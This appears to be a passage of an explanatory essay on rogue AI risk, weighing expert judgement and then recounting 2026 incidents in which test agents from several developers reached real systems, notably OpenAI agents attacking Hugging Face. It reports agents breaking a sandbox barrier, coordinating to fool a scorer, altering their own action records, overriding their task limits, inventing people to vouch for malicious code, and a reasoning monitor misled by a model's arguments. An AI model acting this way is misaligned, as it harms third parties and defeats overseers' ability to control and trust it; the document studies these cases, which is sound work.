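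CERN was more confident than the history justified. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that physicists gave assurances in 1999 that proved substantially mistaken. Two teams showed in 2001 that the LHC could produce black holes under certain assumptions. The 2003 study relied on the theory that such black holes would evaporate almost at once, an effect nobody had observed directly. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, adds that CERN's 2008 review expressed more certainty than the technical paper behind it. According to that paper, the Earth might not trap black holes made by cosmic rays in every scenario. The criticism of the review's wording is fair, but it weakens the conclusion less, because the argument from dense stars does not depend on the Earth trapping black holes.

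### How far to trust a dismissal

A reassuring calculation is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this in a formula. Let *X* mean that the catastrophe happens and *A* that the safety argument is sound. Then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*).

A safety study estimates only the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the study's figure.

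Experts do make mistakes even when the stakes are high. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release between 4 and 8 megatons. It released 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

One objection is that this reasoning would rule out every action, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove beyond all doubt that it is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows how dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. Rogue AI is different because researchers can describe a mechanism, even if they disagree about whether it would work. But the correction matters mainly to people who call the danger impossible or put it at one in a billion, and would hardly change an estimate of 10 per cent.

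### A danger that proved real

Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, described several worms, or self-copying programs, that they had built for useful purposes at a Xerox research centre in California. The centre had more than 100 networked computers, many of them idle at night. A worm spread across idle machines, kept its parts in contact with each other and replaced any part that stopped. One worked as an alarm clock that telephoned people, and another helped produce animations.

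One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running. By morning it had crashed dozens of machines, and when someone restarted one, the worm spread to it and crashed it again. They suspected that a copy had become corrupted, so that it kept trying to spread but could no longer start properly on a new machine. They could not easily find the surviving copies in a large building with some locked rooms. Because of an "ill-formed but very real concern", they had built in an emergency stop, which worked, but 100 machines had already crashed.

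Shoch and Hupp wrote that the biggest problem in managing a worm was controlling its growth. They also found that an ordinary network fault could make a worm multiply. If a broken connection split a two-part worm, each part would treat the other as lost and look for a new partner, which left two worms. They later wrote a program that watched for worms growing too large and could shut them down. Their worms ran only on machines set up to accept them, so the accident did not show that a program could invade computers without their owners' consent, as the Morris worm did in 1988.

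Experts studied all three dangers, so expert attention alone cannot tell a real danger from an unreal one. The cases differed in what the experts found. The physicists identified processes that would prevent the catastrophe, whereas Shoch and Hupp saw a small version of the danger happen. Three selected cases cannot show how often the dangers that experts study turn out to be real. But they suggest that it is more useful to ask, for each step of a rogue AI threat model, whether researchers have found something that would block it or have seen it happen.

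### How much attention should change a belief

Expert attention is still evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much. The rule gives the probability of a claim after someone learns something new. Let *R* mean that a threat is real, in the sense that it could happen as described, and let *S* mean that serious researchers study it. Then

*P*(*R* | *S*) = *P*(*S* | *R*) *P*(*R*) / [*P*(*S* | *R*) *P*(*R*) + *P*(*S* | not *R*) *P*(not *R*)].

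The following numbers are invented. Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent belief that a threat is real. Researchers would study it with probability 0.9 if it were real and 0.6 if it were not. Learning that they study it gives

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14 per cent.

The increase is small because researchers study most unreal threats too. If they studied real and unreal threats equally often, their attention would be no evidence that a threat was real. Learning that no serious researcher had studied the threat would be more informative. With the same numbers, it would lower the person's estimate from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent.

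What researchers find can be much stronger evidence than the fact that they studied a threat. Suppose the probability that a threat is real starts at 14 per cent, and that an experiment would reproduce an important step for 60 per cent of real threats but only 5 per cent of unreal ones. A successful experiment would raise the probability to about 67 per cent. Now suppose instead that researchers dismiss 80 per cent of the unreal threats they study and 5 per cent of the real ones. A dismissal would lower the probability from 14 per cent to about 1 per cent. Nobody has measured these rates for AI threats, so the calculation isn't an estimate of how likely rogue AI is.

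### Weighing experts who disagree

AI experts have looked at much of the same evidence and reached different conclusions. The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered this kind of problem in *Experts* (2001). He asked how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another without first becoming an expert, and he listed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other side;
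- agreement from other experts;
- the judgement of people qualified to assess experts, including formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

A novice usually can't check the technical claims in an expert's argument, but Goldman points out that they can notice when one expert keeps answering objections and the other does not. This is a sign of greater expertise, though not a reliable one, because a practised debater can look well informed. Someone reading about rogue AI can check whether a person who predicts escape explains how the AI would obtain hardware, and whether a person who dismisses the danger has an answer to the break-ins of 2026.

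Counting the experts who hold a view is less helpful than it seems. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong, even a thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman relies on a principle that is not true in general, because opinions can depend on each other and still add some evidence. For example, if followers chose their leader carefully, their choice is some reason to think the leader is worth following.

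Many of the documents on rogue AI depend on each other in this way. Bengio wrote one of the best-known arguments for the danger and also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. The HACCA team, which studied autonomous hacking agents, took one of its two trends from METR, and Anthropic adapted a test that METR's researchers had devised. These researchers have reasons for using each other's work, but a mistake in a shared source could affect several documents at once. The documents are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies. Surveys of experts can have the same weakness.

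Credentials help most when they match the step being judged. Someone who trains language models may know little about how police trace stolen money, and a network security specialist may know little about how a model acquires goals. Track records are short because no AI has yet escaped and caused a catastrophe that experts could have predicted. Forecasts about earlier steps are easier to check. The HACCA team judged that AI could not yet automate a sophisticated cyberattack, and this was out of date within four months. The team had underestimated the danger, but one mistake is too little evidence to show how reliable its forecasts are.

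*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether novices can reliably reach better-justified judgements about which expert to believe. This doubt is reasonable for questions such as whether an AI's goals would stay the same as it improved. It is weaker for questions such as whether an intrusion took place, because a novice can compare the accounts of the intruder's owner, the victim and outside investigators.

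### Companies' interest in warnings

Goldman's point about interests matters here because the companies that sell AI systems also publish many of the warnings about them. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary for security staff, argues that disclosures like OpenAI's "double as capability marketing". A company that announces its model hacked a partner is also advertising the model's abilities. The commentary recommends treating such an account as marketing until someone independent corroborates it. Bayes' rule supports this caution, because a warning is weak evidence if the company would have published it whether or not the danger was serious.

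Disclosures can also harm the company that makes them. The Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Evidence for the attack also comes from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face described the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible, and METR later investigated the agents' behaviour, so it would be unreasonable to dismiss the break-in as an advertisement. There is more reason to be cautious about OpenAI's explanation of why the agents did it, because outside investigators may depend on the company for the records they study. A company's forecasts about its future models are even harder to corroborate.

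An organisation can also have a reason to play down a risk. CERN wanted to start its collider, and four of the five physicists who wrote its 2008 safety review worked there. AI companies have a reason to exaggerate their models' abilities, but they also want customers to trust their agents, which gives them a reason to play down the danger. Ord and colleagues suggest a remedy that does not require anyone to be unbiased. One team tries to assess the risk objectively, another tries to show that the danger is real, and each repeatedly criticises the other's work.

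### Tests mistaken for predictions

SANS Internet Storm Center notes that OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' tendency to refuse harmful requests during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. The company wanted to measure the most the models could do. The break-in was real, but it does not show how often the same models would attack with their usual safeguards in place.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has made a similar complaint about autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). In an online discussion, he wrote that researchers introduced ARA mainly as a benchmark of AI ability, and that people later began to treat it as a threat model. ARA roughly tracks other dangers and is easier to measure, so it makes sense to test for it even if escaped copies are not the main worry. Ngo is more concerned about AI systems that subvert important human institutions.

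Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, replied that ARA is still a reasonable threshold for limiting the danger, because a model that can't manage to rent a server and keep itself running probably can't do much worse things directly. Ngo agreed that failing the test rules out most of the danger, but said this was because the test sets quite a low bar. Their positions are largely compatible. Failing the test is reassuring, and passing it only removes that reassurance. A developer that tests for ARA is not predicting that its model will escape.

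### Long chains and many attempts

Someone with good evidence about each step of a scenario still has to combine it. Imagine 1,000 attempts at a two-step escape. If half of them complete the first step, 500 remain. If one in five of those completes the second, 100 succeed. The overall probability is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 per cent. For a longer chain,

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ,

where each *p* is the probability of a step once all the earlier ones have happened. That condition matters. An AI that has already broken out of a well-guarded sandbox is probably more skilled than most, so its chance of completing the next step is higher than average. A sceptic who ignores this, or who divides the scenario into ever more steps and assigns each a modest number, can make almost anything look impossible.

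Repeated attempts have the opposite effect. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At the rate of break-ins in Anthropic's tests, about one in 23,500 runs, another series of the same length would have a more than 99 per cent chance of containing at least one break-in. Having several possible routes also makes at least one success more likely. For example, an AI that could get hardware by earning money, stealing it or hijacking other people's machines would need only one of those methods to work.

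To see how the two rules combine, suppose an escape takes five steps, each with a one-in-five chance of success. A single attempt would have a 1 in 3,125 chance of succeeding, but 10,000 independent attempts would have about a 96 per cent chance of at least one success.

But real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose one of the five steps is finding a way to pay for hardware, and there is a one-in-five chance that any such way exists. If none exists, every attempt fails, so the chance of at least one success can't exceed 20 per cent, however many attempts there are. A flaw shared by many AI systems would have the opposite effect, because an attempt that worked once would probably work elsewhere. Much of the disagreement about rogue AI is therefore about whether attempts face the same obstacles, and whether those obstacles will last.

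The same arithmetic applies to arguments for safety. Ord and colleagues examined an argument that the danger from an earlier American collider was less than two in a billion per year. The argument needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3 per cent, far larger than the risk the argument was meant to exclude.

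The case against dangerous black holes at the LHC is sturdier because three arguments would all have to fail before there was any danger. First, the black holes should evaporate. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth, where any harm they could do would be apparent by now. If they also lost their charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Several safeguards around an AI can protect people in the same way, but only if the AI can't defeat them all by exploiting one weakness.

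## AI agents that got out of their test environments

The first step of the rogue AI scenario, in which an AI gets beyond its bounds, has already happened. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that their agents had entered other organisations' systems during tests. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face broke through a barrier to reach the internet. In most of the other cases, somebody had left internet access open to the agents, although headlines tended to describe these as escapes too.

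### The test OpenAI was running

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag, from a target program. The instructions named one weakness the agent had to use and stated that any other method would fail. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

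The test's designers estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the named weakness could not yield the flag. According to METR, agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release. The company had trained it to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its hacking filters turned off.

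### Signs of trouble from May to July

OpenAI's August technical report traces the message-sending behind the attack to office work rather than hacking. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not reach. While trying unsuccessfully to get round the block, it left a file on a server that many agents shared. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem deliberately left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, some had used information left on the server to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team had noticed part of the activity.

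In late June, agents being tested on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the shared server. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The managers responsible for security incidents had not yet realised that agents were sending each other messages, or understood why that mattered.

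### The attack on Hugging Face

METR reconstructed the following week from the agents' messages and from transcripts of their actions and reasoning.

| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its tests. It launches at least tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. |
| 8 July | Agents begin communicating again. One that has judged its task impossible starts what becomes the main message board, and more than 50 others join within hours. |
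| 9 July | An agent with the same task and a larger budget takes over the first one's notes and begins assigning work to others. |
| 10 July | Some agents turn to Hugging Face in search of information about the test. |
| 11 July | Agents get into the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. By the afternoon about 700 are taking part. |
| 12 July | At about 01:30 UTC many agents stop at once, including the main coordinators, and the attack fades. |
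| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest. |

The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the shared server's software. They entered Hugging Face using login details left exposed online and weaknesses in the platform's software.

About 1,200 agents used the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. When one agent found the board, its reasoning read, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". The agents divided up the work and adopted signals such as "hold" and "veto" to avoid disrupting each other. Some ran experiments that would give the others useful information but were likely to ruin their own chances on the test. METR believes the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a very long time.

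When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. That rate cannot be generalised to all of OpenAI's agents, because most of the agents it launched never used the board, and those that did were usually already looking for a way to cheat.

OpenAI found that its agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its network and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face later said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. It found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

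### Why the agents attacked

Within hours of starting the board, the agents worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the correct answer to any task. But they had also read the research paper describing the test, and concluded from it that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that got the flag by the wrong method. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so they could fool it.

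The agents broke into a company to get past such a scorer, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not using one. The agents could have submitted their answers on the first night and received full marks.

OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement, on 21 July, that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. METR's explanation is better supported because it draws on what hundreds of agents wrote at the time. Many of them were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. In both explanations, the agents were trying to cheat on a test rather than damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

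METR found, however, that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the information to help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent refused, describing the activity as malicious in a passage that a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* highlighted on the forum LessWrong.

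Some agents also altered parts of the record of their own actions. METR found this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, but only as small, obvious trials.

### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, but when it announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose AI system was responsible. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion using AI, then tried to analyse it with leading commercial models. The models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used an open-weight model on its own machines instead.

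OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert notified OpenAI of unusual activity on its research systems, where agents in other test runs had gained extensive control. A day later the two companies found that login details recovered from OpenAI's agents matched ones that Hugging Face had replaced after the attack.

OpenAI then stopped the tests. By 23 July it had reported shutting down everything that used the experimental family of models and had locked away the weights. Six days later it found and shut down one more version.

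### The limits of METR's inquiry

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They agreed with the company on seven questions to investigate, and the company chose to limit the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the message boards of May and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

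The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate covered a little over 90 per cent of the relevant agents' activity on the board. They could not run new tests on the experimental model because OpenAI had shut off access to it.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. METR saw no sign that the analysis agents had lied, but was not confident it would have noticed if they had. The investigators checked what they could by hand. The broad sequence of events is better supported than any single anecdote, because much of it also appears in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts.

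OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the company had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It also acknowledged that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting decisions. The LessWrong reader called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash.

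### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 test runs, in which it found three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that all three occurred during exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find hidden information. An outside testing company, Irregular, provided the environments. Claude's instructions described the exercises as simulations, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left internet access open.

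Three versions of Claude were involved:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. In four runs it attacked the real one and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in every run that the company was real, but carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details from it to get further into that company's systems. Its reasoning had noted that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it persuaded itself that everything was simulated.
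- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company. It stopped when it realised that its target was real.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach at first had noticed the intrusion.

In July Anthropic blamed the incidents more on the set-up than on the models, calling them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It later changed its mind. In a longer assessment, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the original run and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

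Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because the model kept attacking in most reruns. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. METR's findings about motive call for the same caution, because they rely heavily on the agents' written reasoning.

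The first search had also missed some transcripts. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems. That raised the total from six runs to seven. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This suggests such break-ins were rare in its tests, although Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage of the scan flagged. METR is due to investigate all four incidents under an initial eight-week agreement that gives it wider access than it had at OpenAI.

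### Meta's incident and other cases

On 5 August Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Meta said a mistake by Irregular had given the model internet access (The News, *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*). Mann identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the other company's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*).

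Irregular denied that the model had escaped a sandbox or done anything sophisticated. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* reports that Meta had not named the victim or disclosed whether the model exposed any data. Two days after the disclosure, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) sent Mark Zuckerberg a letter questioning Meta's safeguards and how it decides to relax them for tests. Meta has published much less than OpenAI or Anthropic, so outsiders cannot tell whether its model identified the target as real.

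The software developer Simon Willison keeps a list of such cases. It includes a second OpenAI incident, in which another mistake in an Irregular test let a model attack a real website that shared its name with a fictional target. Willison (2026) also quotes a news report that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, again during an Irregular test. Google knew by July but did not announce it until a newspaper asked in September. The company said its model did no harm and stopped each time it found that a target was real.

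The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, and Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer rejected the code. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because this had not previously seemed necessary.

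| Incident | Internet access | Did agents break a barrier to reach the internet? | Most serious known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Blocked, except for a controlled route to approved software | Yes | Administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's network |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Left open by mistake | No | Break-ins at real organisations, including theft of user data |
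| OpenAI's separate test with Irregular | Left open by mistake | No | Break-in at a real website |
| Meta's incident | Left open by mistake | No | Changes to a company's internal systems |
| AISI's incident | Open on purpose | No | A failed attempt to plant malicious code |

Only the Hugging Face case shows agents defeating a barrier meant to keep them off the internet. The other cases show what agents may do without that barrier, which is also useful to know because the agents people use at work often have internet access.

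The cases are not fully independent, because Irregular was involved in incidents at all four developers. Similar mistakes may therefore explain why so many came to light within a few months. But a shared set-up mistake explains only how the models got online. Models from four developers then broke into real systems, so the behaviour is not peculiar to one company's training.

### Negligence or a warning

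The computer scientist Vishal Misra and the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade blame the escapes on lax security and negligence. On this reading, the companies gave skilled hacking systems a target, turned off their safeguards and did not watch them closely enough, and these failures are enough to explain what the agents did.

OpenAI's own account supports much of this. Its staff saw agents using the message board in May, let the test continue after the June alert, and restarted it in July without understanding how the agents were communicating. OpenAI accepts that it could have acted sooner on some of these signals. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch its test as it ran, and admits it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under those conditions.

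Negligence explains how the agents got the opportunity to leave their test environments, but not why they took it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were outside their task, and Opus 4.7 kept going after it had identified its target as a real company.

Not all the agents had been told to hack something. An agent filling in a spreadsheet made the first attempt to get round OpenAI's internet block. In another case on Willison's list, OpenAI agents working on what appeared to be a web research test spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages by editing public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, later found unauthorised edits by OpenAI's agents on its own sites. Willison also quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US government website. These actions were much less harmful than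 the attack on Hugging Face, but they suggest that agents can exceed their limits during ordinary work too.

Other researchers treat the events as a warning. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and added that it might be the last one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. For example, OpenAI had put each agent in a separate sandbox, but more than a thousand of them still found a way to work together through the message board.

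The worst incidents happened under unusual conditions, which weakens the warning. The models lacked the safeguards that protect released products, the tests rewarded successful hacking, and many tasks were impossible. OpenAI says its safeguards for released products would have identified the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. When Anthropic tested its monitoring tools on its own incidents, most performed well. However, a new monitor that read the models' reasoning to catch faults in it missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's faulty arguments that the environment was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion.

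The two readings are compatible, and the disagreement matters most for deciding what to do next. Proper isolation and monitoring should end the incidents if negligence is the whole explanation, but if the warning is right, more capable agents will sometimes get past good security too. Anthropic accepts part of each view. It believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, and also that Claude should have behaved properly when the isolation failed. The evidence supports this combination. The Hugging Face attack doesn't show how agents would fare against a well-defended sandbox, because OpenAI had missed or misjudged several warnings before it began.

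### The agents still depended on their developers

None of the incidents showed an AI model running on computers outside its developer's control. OpenAI's agents ran commands on computers belonging to Hugging Face and others, but the models directing them stayed on computers OpenAI controlled. Anthropic found that Claude had not copied itself to outside computers in any of the first three incidents.

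The end of the Hugging Face attack shows how dependent the agents were. METR does not know why so many of them stopped early on 12 July, but it suspects that some outside process ended their runs. All 11 agents that its analysis identified as the most important coordinators had stopped by then, and the attack soon slowed. When Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day, some of them decided to wait in case their access returned. An AI that had fully escaped would have needed a way to keep going after losses like these.

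However, a developer can use an off switch only if it knows that it needs to. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time after they got online on 8 July, but it took 12 days, until 20 July, to connect them to the attack. Anthropic took longer and did not discover its January incident until August. The agents in these cases were looking for test answers, but agents with a more dangerous aim would have had the same amount of time.

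### The lawsuit and the European inquiries

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint accuses the company of ignoring warning signs, monitoring its experiments poorly and misleading the public about safety. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If this is correct, the published cases don't fully show how often agents exceed their limits. The figures also don't show how serious the undisclosed incidents were.

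Bonta attributes the attack to negligence by OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports his claim that it was "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices. He is suing under general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so he does not have to prove that an AI escaped human control. He wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations.

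He is also asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. A court could count violations differently, but for a company of OpenAI's size the orders may matter more than the penalties.

OpenAI objects that California has singled it out. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge, and pointed to OpenAI's published reports and strengthened safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google support his claim that the problem is widespread, but they are a weaker defence against the charge that OpenAI ignored its own alerts.

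European regulators have so far asked questions but not brought charges. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the European Commission's AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing their replies. Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could open that month. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) notes that fines could reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales.

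*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers these events, with some arguing that an exemption for research puts this kind of testing outside the law. If they are right, the Act could regulate a model once it is on sale but not while its developer is testing it with the safeguards turned off, as OpenAI was when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

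## Why an AI would act against its operators' wishes

The second step of the rogue AI scenario requires the AI to have a reason to act against its operators' wishes. Agents did act against their operators' wishes in the incidents of 2026, but that alone does not show why. An agent with a lasting aim of its own is more worrying for the later steps, because it could have reason to escape, spread and resist shutdown, while one that breaks rules to finish an assigned job has little reason to continue once the job is over.

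### Three sources of rogue action

In most known cases, the agent seems to have pursued its assigned task overzealously, using means its operators did not allow. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test.

An AI could act against its operators' wishes because it has a lasting aim that its developer did not intend. Developers shape a model's aims indirectly, by adjusting its weights until its behaviour scores well in training, and more than one set of aims can produce the same good scores. A model trained to win people's approval might learn to be helpful, or it might learn to get approval by whatever means work. In the second case, it could carry that aim into every later task.

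A malicious person can also turn an AI against its operators. An outsider might plant false instructions in material the AI reads, or an employee might secretly train it to serve their own ends. In both cases, the AI is carrying out a person's plan. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses catastrophic risks from the company's models, treats deliberately engineered misalignment separately and rates the risk from it as low.

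| Source of the action | Who supplied the goal | When the behaviour should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Overzealous pursuit of a task | The operators | When the task ends, or when honest means are enough |
| Unintended lasting aim | Nobody chose it; it arose in training | Only when people retrain the model or shut it down |
| Malicious instructions | An attacker | When the attacker is satisfied or defenders remove the instructions |

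Only an unintended lasting aim matches the popular idea of an AI with its own agenda, though the line between this and other cases is not always sharp. A person could deliberately give an AI a lasting aim, as in Bengio's example of someone who builds an AI to kill. Some assigned tasks also have no natural end, so an overzealous agent told to keep raising a company's profits indefinitely might act much like an agent with an aim of its own.

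Any of these sources could lead an agent to seize extra computing power, so researchers have to compare its behaviour in different circumstances to tell which one is responsible. If the agent does so only when it cannot finish its task honestly, overzealousness is the most likely explanation. Seizing computing power during many unrelated tasks, or at the expense of its assigned task, would be much stronger evidence of a lasting aim.

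### The instrumental-goals argument

The best-known reason to expect trouble from an AI with almost any goal comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that even a robot built only to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being switched off, break into other machines and copy itself. Being switched off would stop it from winning games, and more computing power would help it win more of them. Bostrom later developed the idea in *Superintelligence*, with his example of the paper-clip maker.

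The argument has four premises:

1. The AI has a goal and chooses its actions by how much they advance it.
2. For most goals, the AI will get further if it stays in operation, keeps the same goal and has more resources.
3. The AI is able to work this out and act on it.
4. Nothing else in its training or its circumstances outweighs these reasons.

If all four are true, the AI will resist shutdown and gather resources even though nobody gave it those goals. Philosophers call these instrumental goals because the AI pursues them only to achieve something else.

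The second premise is the most secure. It has exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to use as little electricity as possible, but developers rarely want an AI like that. The third depends on the AI's abilities, so it becomes easier to satisfy as models improve. Most of the dispute is about the first and fourth.

A small formula shows what the fourth premise adds. Suppose an agent completes its task with probability *p* if it respects its limits and *q* if it breaks them. Let *V* be the weight that its training has given to completing the task, and *C* the weight against breaking the limits, including any expected cost of getting caught. The agent breaks its limits when

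(*q* − *p*) × *V* > *C*.

The second premise implies that *q* is usually larger than *p*, but not that *C* is small. Suppose, using invented values, that *V* = 100, *C* = 50, and an agent can complete a task 60 per cent of the time honestly and 90 per cent of the time by breaking the rules. The left side is 0.3 × 100 = 30, which is less than *C*, so the agent follows the rules. If the task becomes impossible to complete honestly, the left side rises to 0.9 × 100 = 90, which is more than *C*, and the same agent breaks them. Real models probably do not make such a neat calculation, but the example shows how an agent could be trustworthy in ordinary work and still cheat when it cannot finish a task honestly.

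### Objections and replies

Many critics doubt that real models resemble the agent Omohundro and Bostrom pictured, which ranks every outcome by a single measure and picks the best. Developers don't write down such a measure when they build a language model. They first train it to predict human text, then train it on many kinds of task, rewarding honesty and caution as well as success. The result may be closer to a bundle of habits than to a single goal. Even if more resources would help such a model, it might not do harm to get them, just as most people could do more with extra money but few steal it.

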